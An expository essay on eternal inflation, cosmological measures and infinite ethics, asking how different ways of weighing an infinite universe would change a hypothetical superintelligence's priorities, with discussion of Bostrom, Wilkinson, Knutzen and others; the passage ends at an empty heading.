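# How the choice of cosmological measure would change a superintelligence's priorities

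## Why an infinite universe makes outcomes hard to weigh

A cosmological measure is a rule that assigns finite relative weights to events in an infinite universe, so that we can say how common each kind of event is. Physicists devised such rules because some of their theories imply a universe in which everything possible happens infinitely often, and these theories predict very little without a way to distinguish common events from rare ones. Many ethical theories have the same problem, because they compare outcomes by adding up the good and bad lives in them, and those sums are uninformative when they are infinite.

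Suppose a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, aims at good outcomes and controls the resources of one galaxy. It can use them soon to support many good lives, or store them without risk and support ten times as many equally good lives in the far future. In a finite universe, it would wait, because waiting leads to a larger total of good lives. In a universe that already holds infinitely many good lives, neither plan changes the total, so the agent needs another basis for comparison. It could ask which plan makes good lives more common, but that comparison requires a measure, and some measures give later events far less weight than earlier ones. Under such a measure, the smaller, earlier population can count for more than the larger, later one.

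### Inflation and pocket universes

Inflation is the hypothesis that space expanded extremely rapidly before the hot, dense phase that people usually call the big bang. The physicist Alan Guth gives several reasons to believe it in *Eternal inflation and its implications*, and the uniformity of the sky is perhaps the easiest to state. The radiation left over from the early universe has the same intensity in every direction to one part in 100,000, once astronomers correct for the Earth's motion. Without inflation, distant regions could have evened out in time only if signals had travelled at about 100 times the speed of light. Inflation would explain the uniformity because a microscopic region could have evened out first and then stretched until it was larger than everything now visible.

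In this branch of physics, a vacuum is a stable or long-lived state of space in which any small change would raise its energy. Each vacuum has its own physical constants, and one vacuum may decay into another. In the simplest picture, a high-energy vacuum with repulsive gravity, called a false vacuum, drives inflation. It decays at random, as a radioactive substance does, and wherever it decays, inflation stops and ordinary matter and radiation appear. A region where inflation has ended is called a pocket universe, and everything astronomers observe lies inside one.

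The false vacuum also expands, and Guth argues that in any workable model it expands much faster than it decays. He illustrates this with a one-dimensional region of false vacuum that expands until its length has tripled. By then about a third of it has turned into a pocket universe, and the rest forms two inflating regions, each as large as the original. In the next round, those two regions produce two more pocket universes and four inflating regions. After ten rounds there are 1,023 pocket universes and 1,024 inflating regions, and the process continues without end. Eternal inflation is the hypothesis that the real universe behaves this way, with rapid expansion always continuing somewhere and producing new pocket universes like ours.

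The case is less direct in other models, where inflation ends when a field rolls gradually down a slope of energy. While an inflating region grows about twentyfold in volume, quantum fluctuations push the field up the slope in some places and down in others. If the field has more than a one-in-twenty chance of ending up higher than it started, the total volume of inflating space increases over that time.

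Pocket universes may differ from one another. String theory, an unconfirmed theory that unites gravity with quantum mechanics, seems to allow an enormous number of vacua. *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (Schellekens, 2013) cites an estimate of 10^500. New vacua form inside old ones much as bubbles form in boiling water, a comparison from *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026). Schellekens attaches "three big IF's" to the idea that eternal inflation fills space with all these vacua: that the process continues forever, that it reaches every vacuum, and that ours is one of them.

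A universe of this kind could be infinite in space, in time, or in the number of its pocket universes, and it can be infinite in one of these respects but finite in another. A pocket universe with finite volume might last forever, and one with infinite volume might collapse after a finite time without disturbing inflation elsewhere. Whether space is infinite can also depend on how time is measured, as Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin explain in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*. By a clock that covers the whole of spacetime, the universe may have a finite volume at every moment, with each pocket universe growing at its edges without end. Inhabitants of a pocket universe date events from the end of inflation in their own neighbourhood. By their clock, all the places where the same time has passed since inflation ended exist at once, and because the pocket universe grows without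 end, there are infinitely many of them.

### Why every possible history would recur

Knobe and colleagues, a philosopher and two physicists, argue that an infinite universe would contain every physically possible history infinitely many times. Infinite size alone would not guarantee this, since such a universe could be empty almost everywhere and contain only finitely many lives. Their argument builds on Garriga and Vilenkin's earlier physics paper, *Many worlds in one*.

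The argument begins with a finite region, say one as large as the observable universe, over a finite time. The region is divided into small cells, and the range of each physical quantity into bins. A history lists the bin for every quantity in every cell at every moment. In classical physics the cells and bins could shrink without limit, so the number of histories would be infinite. Quantum mechanics sets a limit, because histories that are too similar interfere with one another and no longer count as separate alternatives. With N cells and B bins, the number of histories is finite and at most B^N. For cells of the Planck length, the scale at which current theories of space break down, Garriga and Vilenkin put the natural logarithm of the number of histories at no more than about 10^244. For cells the size of an atom, the logarithm is below 10^150.

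Suppose there are infinitely many such regions, all starting from nearly the same conditions and developing independently. If a history has probability p > 0 in each region, the chance that it occurs in none of n regions is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small p is. Across infinitely many regions, the history occurs infinitely often with probability 1. Knobe and colleagues grant that exceptions are conceivable, but the exceptions have probability zero.

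The conclusion applies to every good life, every bad life, and every copy of an agent, meaning another agent in the same state and the same apparent situation. If only total value matters, no finite good or harm makes a difference, because none can change the total. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this result infinitarian paralysis.

This argument assumes that space is infinite, that its regions are statistically alike and independent, and that physical quantities stay within bounds. The last assumption is not guaranteed, since gravity allows the density of matter to rise without limit inside black holes. Garriga and Vilenkin therefore group together all densities above a certain threshold, on the ground that observers could not tell them apart. They also argue separately from a proposed limit on the entropy of any finite region, which would cap the number of distinct quantum states. They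 call the whole argument "far from being a rigorous proof". A later commentary, *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (2013), adds that it depends on formulating quantum mechanics in terms of histories that do not interfere.

The problem for ethics would remain even if the count of histories failed and no two planets were ever quite the same. If space is infinite and every sufficiently large region has at least some fixed chance of containing happy and unhappy lives, there will still be infinitely many of both. The key assumption is that space or time is infinite.

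### How open the question is

Observations have not settled whether space is infinite. *The Generalized Second Law and the Spatial Curvature Index* (Pavón, 2025) explains that, in the simplest models, flat or negatively curved (open) space has infinite volume, while positively curved (closed) space has finite volume. The curvature parameter Ω_k is zero for flat space, positive for open space and negative for closed space. In *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies*, Giarè, Lee and Di Valentino (2026) combined recent data on the background radiation, galaxies and supernovae and found Ω_k = 0.0024 ± 0.0011, which mildly favours open space. That estimate assumes that dark energy, whatever is now accelerating the universe's expansion, has a constant density. When they let dark energy vary, the estimate fell to 0.0011 ± 0.0013 with one supernova catalogue and 0.0008 ± 0.0013 with another,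 both compatible with flat space. They see no robust case for an open or a closed universe.

Better measurements may not help much in determining whether the universe is infinite, because a large enough closed universe looks flat from inside, and even flat space can be finite if it wraps around. Some theorists have other reasons to favour a closed universe. *Open case for a closed universe* (Burwig and Easson, 2025) proves that a changing universe with closed space can be free of singularities, complete in past and future, and consistent with a standard condition on energy all at once, while one with flat or open space cannot. This supports a closed universe only if one expects the universe to have all those properties.

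The length of the future is just as uncertain. If dark energy is constant, our pocket universe expands indefinitely unless its vacuum decays. Giarè and colleagues find that the data persistently favor dark energy that changes. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) fits data of this kind with a model in which the underlying cosmological constant is negative, and the expansion reverses and ends in a big crunch. That outcome depends heavily on the model. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) treats it as one of three scenarios. In the other two, dark energy either recovers its strength or fades almost to zero but stays positive.

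Eternal inflation would produce infinitely many pocket universes, and Guth regards inflation as "almost always eternal" once it starts. The strongest objections come from research on what a quantum theory of gravity would permit. A survey of that research, *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Swampland* (2025), reports an argument by the physicist Tom Banks that eternal inflation would need infinitely many quantum states, although the entropy of the universe appears to be finite. The survey also describes concrete models in which inflation is eternal. *Classical and Stochastic Trans-Planckian Censorship* (Guleryuz, 2026) examines a conjecture that limits how long inflation can last. Eternal inflation remains possible if the limit applies to the path of a single observer, but is ruled out in nearly all the cases studied if the limit applies to the whole region that grows from an initial patch. *Addressing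 the so called quantum/classical "divide" in gravitational contexts* (2025) raises a more basic objection, finding "no solid argument" for eternal inflation on the view that quantum states physically collapse.

Physicists disagree about inflation and the multiverse. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,675 responses through an open online questionnaire, so its figures describe the respondents and not the whole profession. Of these respondents, 50.8 percent preferred inflation as the explanation for the early universe's puzzles. A smaller group, 19.9 percent, explained the constants of nature by a multiverse in which observers arise where conditions allow, while 26.0 percent took the constants as brute facts.

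An infinite universe is a serious but unestablished hypothesis. Even if an agent that maximises expected value gives only a one percent probability to a universe with infinitely many good and bad lives, its expected total value will still be infinite or undefined.

### Counting the same lives in a different order

A natural response is to compare proportions in place of totals. Let there be infinitely many happy lives, H1, H2, H3 and so on, and infinitely many unhappy lives, U1, U2, U3 and so on. List them alternately:

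H1, U1, H2, U2, H3, U3, …

After 300 entries, 150 of the lives are happy, and the share stays near one half however far the list runs. Now list them with two unhappy lives after each happy one:

H1, U1, U2, H2, U3, U4, H3, U5, U6, …

Of the first 300 lives in this list, 100 are happy, and the share settles at one third. Both lists include every life exactly once. Other orders can give any share from zero to one. *Inflation*, a review of the theory, makes the same point with whole numbers. Half of them are odd in the usual order, but two thirds seem to be odd in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, and so on.

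Unlike items on a list, real lives have positions in space and time, and within one pocket universe these positions nearly supply the right order for counting. Knobe and colleagues propose counting the lives inside a sphere and letting the sphere grow. The share then converges to the same value wherever the sphere is centred, because conditions are much the same everywhere on large scales.

The hope fails in an eternally inflating universe, as a small extension of Guth's illustration shows. Suppose one new pocket universe forms in the first round, and the number of new ones doubles each round. Each pocket universe contains one happy life, one round after it forms, and one unhappy life, two rounds after it forms. Counting pocket by pocket, half of all lives are happy. Counting everything that has happened by the end of round ten gives 511 happy lives and 255 unhappy ones, so about two thirds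 are happy, and the share stays close to that in every later round. This is because about half of the pocket universes that have had their happy life are still too young to have had their unhappy one.

In this toy universe, each round of delay halves the weight of a life. A superintelligence that ranked its plans by the second way of counting would accept a delay of three rounds in exchange for ten times as many lives, since that delay divides the weight of each life by eight. It would refuse a delay of four rounds, which divides the weight by sixteen. A superintelligence that counted pocket by pocket would accept any delay for the same gain.

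### What a measure is and what it could be for

The second way of counting in the example uses a cutoff, a rule that keeps a finite part of spacetime and counts only the events inside it. Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, define a large family of measures in this way. Choose a finite piece of space as a starting surface, and follow paths from it into the future until a chosen clock reads some final time. Count the events of type A and of type B in the region that the paths sweep out, and take the ratio. Then move the final time later and later. The measure assigns A and B the relative weight

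P(A) / P(B) = the limit of N(A) / N(B) as the final time goes to infinity.

Guth and Vanchurin expected the result not to depend on the starting surface. But it can depend crucially on which time variable the rule uses, and relativity allows many ways to extend one across all of spacetime. They did not claim to know the correct measure and thought that nobody else did. Janssen still described the problem as unsolved in 2026.

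Physicists want a measure so that they can make predictions. In 1987 Steven Weinberg calculated that galaxies could not form if the energy of empty space were much above 10^-118 in the natural units of quantum gravity. Astronomers later measured a value of about 10^-120. If that energy differs between pocket universes, and ours is typical of those that contain galaxies, then observers should find a value roughly like this one, not far below Weinberg's limit. But what is typical depends on how pocket universes are counted, so a different measure may give a different prediction. Observations that conflict with a measure's predictions are evidence against that measure.

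The other possible use of a cosmological measure is to weight value. Value weighting is the ethical premise that an experience counts in proportion to the weight the measure gives it. With that premise, the superintelligence can compare its two plans even though both leave the total infinite. Without it, the superintelligence can use a measure to determine how common suffering is, but not whether rarer suffering matters less. Observations can't test the premise, so even a measure that predicts well would still need a separate argument before it could guide choices.

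Both jobs are harder because most observers may be Boltzmann brains, which form by random fluctuation rather than by evolution in an ordered universe. A pocket universe whose expansion keeps accelerating eventually goes dark, but Janssen explains that its empty space keeps a minute temperature, which is enough for Boltzmann brains to keep appearing over unlimited time. By the simplest count, almost every observer is then a Boltzmann brain, and an agent that weighted value by that count would give almost all its concern to them.

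## How value can shrink to whether something exists at all

An agent without a measure can still compare totals, but in an infinite universe almost nothing it does will change them. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom, 2011) derives this result from a few premises that many people accept.

The value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts, which may be experiences, lives or societies. The world is what Bostrom calls canonically infinite, which means that for some fixed amount ε greater than zero, infinitely many parts are worth at least ε and infinitely many are worth −ε or less. The amount must be fixed because infinitely many goods worth 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to only 2, whereas infinitely many goods worth at least ε add up to infinity. Any act changes only a finite amount of good or bad. In the standard arithmetic of infinite sizes, adding a finite quantity to an infinite one, or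 subtracting it, leaves the same infinite quantity.

The world therefore holds the same infinite good and the same infinite bad whatever the agent does. If the rightness of an act depends on how much value it adds, all acts are equally right, including causing a holocaust and preventing one. Subtracting the bad from the good does not give a definite total, because the result, like the share of happy lives, depends on the order of counting. Infinitely many parts worth +1 and infinitely many worth −1 add up to plus infinity in one order and to minus infinity in another.

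This problem, called infinitarian paralysis, affects more than utilitarianism. Many people believe in duties and prohibitions but also think that, within those limits, doing more good is better. That second part of their view stops giving any guidance. Using averages doesn't obviously help, since one agent's finite effect also disappears in an average over an infinite universe.

The premise about finite effects is perhaps the easiest to doubt. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, argues that if matter keeps moving forever, almost every act has infinitely many effects. Raising a hand deflects photons, some of which escape into space, and eventually one of the resulting disturbances pushes a telescope's detector over its threshold and wins an astronomer a prize. But giving up the premise does not remove the paralysis. A gift to charity has some short-term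 value m, and burning down a neighbour's house has a much lower short-term value n. If each act also causes infinite good and infinite bad later, the totals are m + ∞ − ∞ and n + ∞ − ∞, which are both undefined. If good outweighs bad in the long run, both totals are infinite. Even if good and bad balance on average, the running total never settles, because chance produces runs of good or bad effects of any length.

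### What still changes the ranking

Some changes make a difference even when finite ones do not. A total can go from finite to infinite or back. And if an agent keeps a list of the kinds of thing that exist, a missing kind can be added.

Bostrom describes the extended decision rule, which uses the first sort of change. For each act, let P(∞+) be the probability that the world contains infinite good and only finite bad, and P(∞−) the probability that it contains infinite bad and only finite good. The agent keeps the acts for which P(∞+) − P(∞−) is largest. If several acts tie, it chooses the one that gives the world the highest expected value, assuming the world is finite.

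The rule ends the paralysis, since ordinary good acts usually win the tie-break. But it also gives any change in the first quantity priority over everything finite. In Bostrom's example, the rule requires an act that raises the probability of infinite good by 0.00000000000001 percent, even though the act is certain to devastate a million human species. Even when the rule gives a sensible verdict, the reason is strange. As evidence for an infinite universe grows, the whole case against genocide comes to depend on the remaining chance that the universe is finite, or on some faint link between genocide and infinite value.

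Presence-or-absence fanaticism takes three forms, which are easy to confuse because they all neglect ordinary finite goods. A totals-only ranking compares worlds only by whether the total of good or bad is infinite. A kinds-only ranking compares them by which kinds of experience occur at all, assuming that repeats add nothing. A long-shot ranking may give weight to finite amounts, but in it any chance of an infinite gain, however tiny, outweighs every finite good.

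Suppose a superintelligence can cure a disease. For simplicity, assume that this disease is the only source of suffering in the universe and that every patient experiences it in exactly the same way.

| What the agent could do | Totals-only ranking | Kinds-only ranking | Long-shot ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure a million patients while infinitely many stay ill | No gain | No gain | A finite gain |
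| Cure all but a million of infinitely many patients | A gain, since suffering becomes finite | No gain, since the experience still occurs | An infinite gain |
| Cure the last patient in the universe | No gain, since suffering was already finite | A gain, since the experience disappears | A finite gain |

The case in the first row is the one an agent in an infinite universe would face, and there the totals-only and kinds-only rankings give no reason to cure anyone. The long-shot ranking does, but only if no other use of the same resources offers a 1 in 10^100 chance of an infinite gain.

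### Whether repeats add value

The kinds-only ranking depends on the claim that repeats add nothing. That would be true if identical brains shared a single experience, a view Bostrom calls Unification in *Quantity of experience* (2006). He defends the opposite view, Duplication, which holds that two identical conscious brains have two separate experiences, even though nobody could tell them apart from the inside.

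If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain. Torture would cause no new pain if some other brain, anywhere, were already in the state that the victim's brain enters. In an infinite universe with chance processes like ours, such a brain exists with probability 1, so nobody could cause any pain or pleasure. Bostrom finds it much more plausible that people can cause both.

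One could object that the facts about consciousness need not suit our moral hopes. Bostrom also has an argument from evidence, which does not depend on ethics. Astronomers measure the temperature of the background radiation at 2.7 K, but in an infinite universe some observers are deceived and read 3.1 K. The measurement is evidence because, if the true temperature is 2.7 K, readings of 2.7 K are vastly more frequent than readings of 3.1 K. Under Unification, each exact experience occurs only once, so the frequencies would presumably be the same whatever the temperature was, and we could learn nothing about it from observation. This argument seems to answer the objection, but because both readings occur infinitely often, calling one "more frequent" already presupposes a measure.

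Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical inputs, and a surgeon who swaps them piece by piece. You never seem to move, yet your brain matter ends up at the other end of the table, so Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom answers that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that throughout the operation there are two brains and each has an experience.

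For minds that run on computers, the number of experiences may not be a whole number. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind. Sliding an insulating sheet along the middle of every component turns it into two computers running the same program. Moving them apart afterwards changes nothing important, so the second experience must come from adding the insulation. If the insulation is patchy or leaky, he argues, there can be a fractional number of identical experiences. A superintelligence that wanted to produce as much happy experience as possible would therefore have to decide how much a half-separated pair of minds counts.

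Two identical experiences might be worth no more than one. Schwitzgebel compares a cosmos that runs from a big bang to a big crunch and then stops, one that runs through exactly the same events twice, and one that repeats them forever. If a single run is worth x, two runs might be worth x, 2x, something in between, or less than x. Rarity seems to add value in some cases, since a billion *Mona Lisas* would each be worth very little. Schwitzgebel suspects this reflects how markets work more than anything true of the cosmos.

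Schwitzgebel's example is a goldfish that remembers only the last thirty seconds and swims round a ring-shaped pool every two minutes. On each lap it happily meets the same reeds and goldfish as if for the first time. Anyone who stopped it would harm it, however many identical laps it had already swum. He grants that the first lap may be special and that later laps may add less, but as long as what they add does not shrink towards zero, endless repetition has infinite value.

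The goldfish example makes it hard to believe that an experience loses its value because an identical one has happened before. The comparison with copies in distant galaxies is imperfect, because the goldfish is a single animal with an interest in continuing to live, and the copies have no such interest in one another. But a patient in this galaxy is no less ill because a stranger elsewhere is ill in exactly the same way.

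Rejecting the kinds-only ranking brings back the infinite totals if each repeat is worth at least some fixed positive amount, and the paralysis argument then applies again. If each repeat is instead worth half as much as the one before, the total is finite but still impossible to change, because one more repeat adds nothing once infinitely many have occurred.

### What an infinite universe could lack

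An infinite universe need not contain everything. In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik repeats Vilenkin's example of the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, …, which contains infinitely many whole numbers but no even ones. If the universe did already contain everything infinitely often, no agent could add a new kind of thing or turn a finite total into an infinite one.

The argument that every history recurs assumes that each history has some fixed probability in every region, which may not be true. Suppose an event has a probability of 1/4 in the first region, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. These probabilities add to 1/2, so the chance that the event happens anywhere is at most 1/2, even though there are infinitely many regions. Whole classes of history will also be missing if eternal inflation never reaches the vacua that would allow them.

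The recurrence argument also covers only finite regions over finite times, a gap that matters more for an ambitious agent. It guarantees every possible conversation and every possible civilisation of a given length, but not a mind that thinks forever. Such a mind may be physically impossible, or it may require conditions that never arise by chance, in which case none would exist until someone built it.

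### What a superintelligence would pursue

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One would spend it on bednets and would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other does speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, positronium computers could run blissful minds forever. Wilkinson calls the case Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who argued that a computation could run forever on a finite supply of energy if it hibernated at intervals. If the donation has one chance in 10^100 of making the difference between infinitely many blissful lives and none, an agent that maximises expected total value would still fund the research, even if the bednets saved a billion lives.

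A superintelligence that controlled a galaxy would face the same choice on a larger scale. It could also look beyond known physics. Bostrom considers the possibility that our descendants will discover new laws that let them create infinitely many people in an otherwise finite cosmos. His rule would make the search for such possibilities a top priority, since understanding them even slightly better would be worth more than any finite good.

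In practice, an agent of this kind may act much as common morality recommends. If infinite value is most likely to come from the discoveries of a flourishing later civilisation, the agent should end hunger and avoid wars. Bostrom calls this kind of premise an empirical stabilising assumption. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find it plausible that the two agree for now, but point out that the reasons would still be bizarre. The main reason not to smoke would be the chance of living until someone finds a way to give you infinite value, and the misery of lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

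They also describe a case in which the overlap ends. A civilisation has reached the limits of technology and is very confident, though not certain, that infinite value is impossible. It can build an extremely good utopia or keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If it cares above all about infinite value, it will probably devote nearly all its resources to the search, even as it grows surer that the search is hopeless. Survival and growth serve both aims only while there is still something to learn that would be useful for both. A superintelligence could reach the point where nothing like that is left to learn much sooner than a human civilisation would. From then on, putting a long shot at infinite value first would deprive its beneficiaries of almost everything they could have had.

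### Universes made in a laboratory

Creating new universes is the most direct way to turn a finite total into an infinite one. This would involve compressing a little matter into a state that inflates. Andrei Linde, a founder of inflation theory, suggested that a milligram might be enough and that infinitely many universes would result. From outside, the experiment would look like a microscopic black hole that emits some radiation and vanishes. Its makers could not enter the new universe, draw energy from it or watch it develop.

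It is unclear whether this is possible. In 1987 Edward Farhi and Alan Guth found that, on plausible assumptions, the process would have to begin from a singularity, although quantum tunnelling might avoid this. In 2006 Nobuyuki Sakai and colleagues proposed starting from a magnetic monopole, a particle with only one magnetic pole. Several theories predict that monopoles exist, but nobody has found one, and making one would take far more energy than present accelerators can supply.

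Tomasik thinks that many kinds of superintelligence would at least consider creating new universes, because any agent whose goals extend to everything it causes has to ask what would happen inside them. An AI that only wanted more paperclips would have a reason to create such universes. When he asked about 100 people online whether they favoured creating them, 37 said yes and 62 said no.

He argues that nobody should. As long as a random universe has some chance of containing suffering, infinitely many universes will contain infinite suffering, including endless repetitions of the Holocaust. People who prioritize preventing misery, or who think good ends cannot justify torture, should therefore oppose the project more strongly than almost anything else.

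This argument has the same structure as the argument for creating universes. An agent that asks only whether infinite good exists must create a laboratory universe if it can, while one that asks only whether infinite suffering exists must prevent this, whatever finite loss that causes. Both agents rank outcomes only by totals, but they use different totals. Under Bostrom's rule, which uses both totals, creating a laboratory universe earns no credit. Such a universe would contain both infinite good and infinite bad, so it would not raise P(∞+) or P(∞−), the probabilities of worlds where only one of the two is infinite. It would also leave behind a canonically infinite world, in which no later finite act could change the totals.

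All of this assumes that the universe is finite. Guth has noted that natural inflation, if it is eternal, multiplies pocket universes exponentially on timescales as short as 10^-37 seconds, so no laboratory could match that rate. Carl Shulman, a researcher quoted by Tomasik, concludes that an infinite multiverse will contain infinite happiness and infinite suffering whatever anyone does. Making universes could change only the measure of that happiness and suffering, and on various proposals even the measure would stay the same.

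Tomasik is not entirely convinced. Adding squares to an infinite checkerboard gives back the same checkerboard, which supports Shulman. But if there is a bubble above every whole number and a second bubble is added above every multiple of 25, there seem to be more bubbles than before, even though the number is unchanged in the standard arithmetic of infinite sizes. The average along the number line has risen from 1 bubble per number to 1.04. The intuition that something has been added is about this density, and it makes sense only because the numbers come in an order. Pocket universes have no obvious order, so whether a new one adds anything depends on which measure is right.

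### The case for fanaticism and the case against

Few people defend the totals-only and kinds-only rankings, but the long-shot ranking has serious defenders. Wilkinson argues for a version that involves only finite values. It holds that for any sure good and any probability above zero, there is some finite prize large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better than the sure good. He acknowledges that most people recoil from this, but replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In the studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, and many people rated an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk.

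The simplest positive argument proceeds by small steps. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 percent, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and dies that night. Anyone who thinks the last ticket is worse than the first must refuse one of the trades or accept that a series of improvements can end in something worse than the start.

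Someone might refuse one of the trades, but Wilkinson tries to show that refusing has unwelcome consequences. Suppose that some sure good v is at least as good as a one-in-a-billion chance of any prize. If some smaller sure good is worse than such a chance, then multiplying every value in that comparison by the same number can reverse the verdict, even though the comparison's structure hasn't changed. If no smaller sure good is worse, then even the most trivial one is at least as good as a one-in-a-billion chance of paradise. In that case, somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, there must be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, where a prize at the lower probability, however large, is never better than a prize at the higher one, however small.

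Another argument concerns things the agent cannot affect. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, an agent can either create some lives with a tiny probability or create a trillion times as many with a trillion times the probability. On views that reject long shots, the second option may be no better, merely because of lives that might exist in another galaxy whatever the agent does. Wilkinson similarly argues that those who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, or fail to rank options as they already know they would if they learned more, or both. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, he has since defended this argument against objections from the philosophers Russell and Goodsell.

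The case against fanaticism rests on more than intuition. Consider a gamble with a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on forever. Its expected value is infinite, so an agent that maximises expected value prefers the gamble to any prize it could yield. Suppose there are two such gambles, independent of each other. Whatever the agent wins from the first, it would exchange those winnings for the second, even though the two gambles are equally good before either is played. Beckstead and Thomas show that every view that favours long shots has a problem of this sort, whether or not it uses expected value. They also show that fanaticism about finite prizes leads to fanaticism about infinite ones. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some huge finite prize is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better too.

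Ignoring very small probabilities would block these arguments, but, oddly, a chance just below the cutoff of creating 10^80 lives would then be no better than a chance just above it of creating one life. It also wouldn't remove infinities from an agent's calculations. Bostrom observes that an infinite universe is more probable than a meltdown at any particular nuclear reactor, a risk nobody thinks we should ignore. Ignoring infinite possibilities outright distorts other decisions. In his example, a funder must choose between a research group whose theory implies an infinite universe and a slightly weaker group whose theory implies a finite one. The funder supports the weaker group because it disregards every world in which the first theory is true. An agent also can't count on far-fetched chances of infinite good and infinite bad to cancel out, because they would have to cancel exactly, and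 even the smallest remainder would determine the decision.

Another objection is that an individual lives only once and is almost certain to lose every long shot it takes. Wilkinson answers that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and that enough agents taking enough long shots will eventually win some. This answer works for independent gambles, but Dyson's Wager depends on the structure of the universe, which all the gamblers share, so they all lose if that structure rules out unending computation.

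The defence has a deeper difficulty if the universe is infinite. When Wilkinson argues that remote events should not affect a choice, he treats the value of the unaffected background as a finite number that the agent can add to every outcome. The prize in Dyson's Wager is better than its alternatives because those alternatives are finite. Yet he also thinks it plausible that the world contains infinitely many decision-makers. If it already contains infinitely many blissful lives and infinitely many wretched ones, winning the wager leaves both totals unchanged. To keep taking long shots, an agent would have to bet that the universe is finite, or judge its acts by the difference they make rather than by the resulting total.

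## Whether one agent's choices can make a difference

A superintelligence with a perfect way to rank infinite worlds would still need to know which of those worlds its actions could bring about. Arguably, all its options lead to worlds of the same rank.

### Averages that no single agent can move

An agent that saves a billion lives has saved one in a thousand of the nearest trillion people, but only one in 10^11 of the nearest 10^20. An act that adds a finite amount of value D to a population of n people raises the average by D/n, which tends to zero as n grows. The average over an infinite population is the limit of these finite averages, so it is the same whether the agent saves the billion or lets them die.

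Density has the same problem. Bostrom defines a universe's value density as the good minus the bad inside a sphere, divided by the sphere's size, as the sphere grows without limit. If the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales, this density is a single number and can be multiplied by probabilities like any ordinary amount of value. But one person's finite effect does not change it, so Bostrom concludes that density cannot guide an individual acting alone.

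Under a cosmological measure defined by a growing cutoff, adding a billion events does not change the limiting ratio, because the total count grows without end.

An agent could affect infinitely many people without changing a density, if those people were spread too thinly. For example, an agent that saved one person at each of the positions 1, 4, 9, 16, … along an endless row would save infinitely many people. They would be one in ten of the first hundred, one in a hundred of the first 10,000, and a share of zero in the limit. A density changes only if the effects recur at a steady rate across the whole universe.

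### If every history happens anyway

Knutzen (2024), in *Every History*, argues more generally that nobody can improve an infinite universe. His premises are that the universe contains every finite history the laws of physics allow, and that nothing anyone does affects which of these histories occur.

In our region, Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and the First World War followed. If Princip could have decided otherwise, then somewhere a man just like him did, and the war never happened there. The same goes for everyday choices. Suppose you can help someone called Ayumi, and agents like you help people like Ayumi two thirds of the time. Knutzen holds that physical laws explain this ratio, not your decision. In his view, you make a local difference, because Ayumi would be worse off without you, but no global difference. He describes such choices as "self-locating rather than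 world-determining", since they only determine which of the many histories you are in.

The argument requires other agents whose lives closely match ours up to a choice and then diverge. It does not require exact repetition, or that every possible history occurs. Knutzen thinks that if only 95 percent of them occurred, we would still be unable to change the overall pattern. Such agents could be missing if the range of histories had large gaps. For example, the history most like ours might be one in which complex animals never evolved, so that nobody else faces a choice like ours. Knutzen answers that such gaps would require some mechanism to keep matter from falling into similar arrangements, and that we have no reason to believe in one. He also sets aside acts whose effects never end, because our part of the universe is probably heading for heat death.

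Knutzen does not conclude that we have no reason to help people in need, and considers a flaw somewhere in the argument far more probable. His argument is aimed at impartial consequentialists, who judge acts by their value from no particular point of view. They might reply that helping Ayumi makes her better off and nobody worse off, which is enough to make the world better. Knutzen is willing to grant this principle, but he doubts that an impartial agent has any reason to care which history it is in. He makes the same point about human survival. Humanity died out in the Pleistocene in some histories and lasts for billions of years in others, and an impartial view gives no special importance to ours. Even if the right rule for infinite worlds lets agents ignore whatever they cannot affect, as Tarsney and Wilkinson argue, he thinks this leaves open why an impartial agent should care which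 history it is in. He proposes building a "view from here" into ethics, which he believes both consequentialists and their opponents can do.

Knutzen's argument seems too quick as a reply to the impartial consequentialist. An agent can care about Ayumi, whether or not she is nearby, because it cares about everyone and she is the person whose life depends on this choice. The argument is much stronger against an agent that sees the universe only as a pattern of frequencies, because helping one more person doesn't change the pattern. An agent that weights value by how common things are sees the universe this way.

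How much an infinite universe matters to an agent depends on the agent's goal. Knobe and colleagues consider a woman who wants to go jogging, a father who comforts his crying daughter, and a donor who wants the world to contain more goldfinches. The jogger and the father can still achieve their goals if infinitely many others resemble them, but the donor can't, because nobody can increase an infinite number of goldfinches. The donor might settle for having more of them "around here". Similarly, a superintelligence built to make the universe as happy as possible would have to deal with this problem, while one built to protect the people of one planet could ignore it.

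### Counting only the difference within reach

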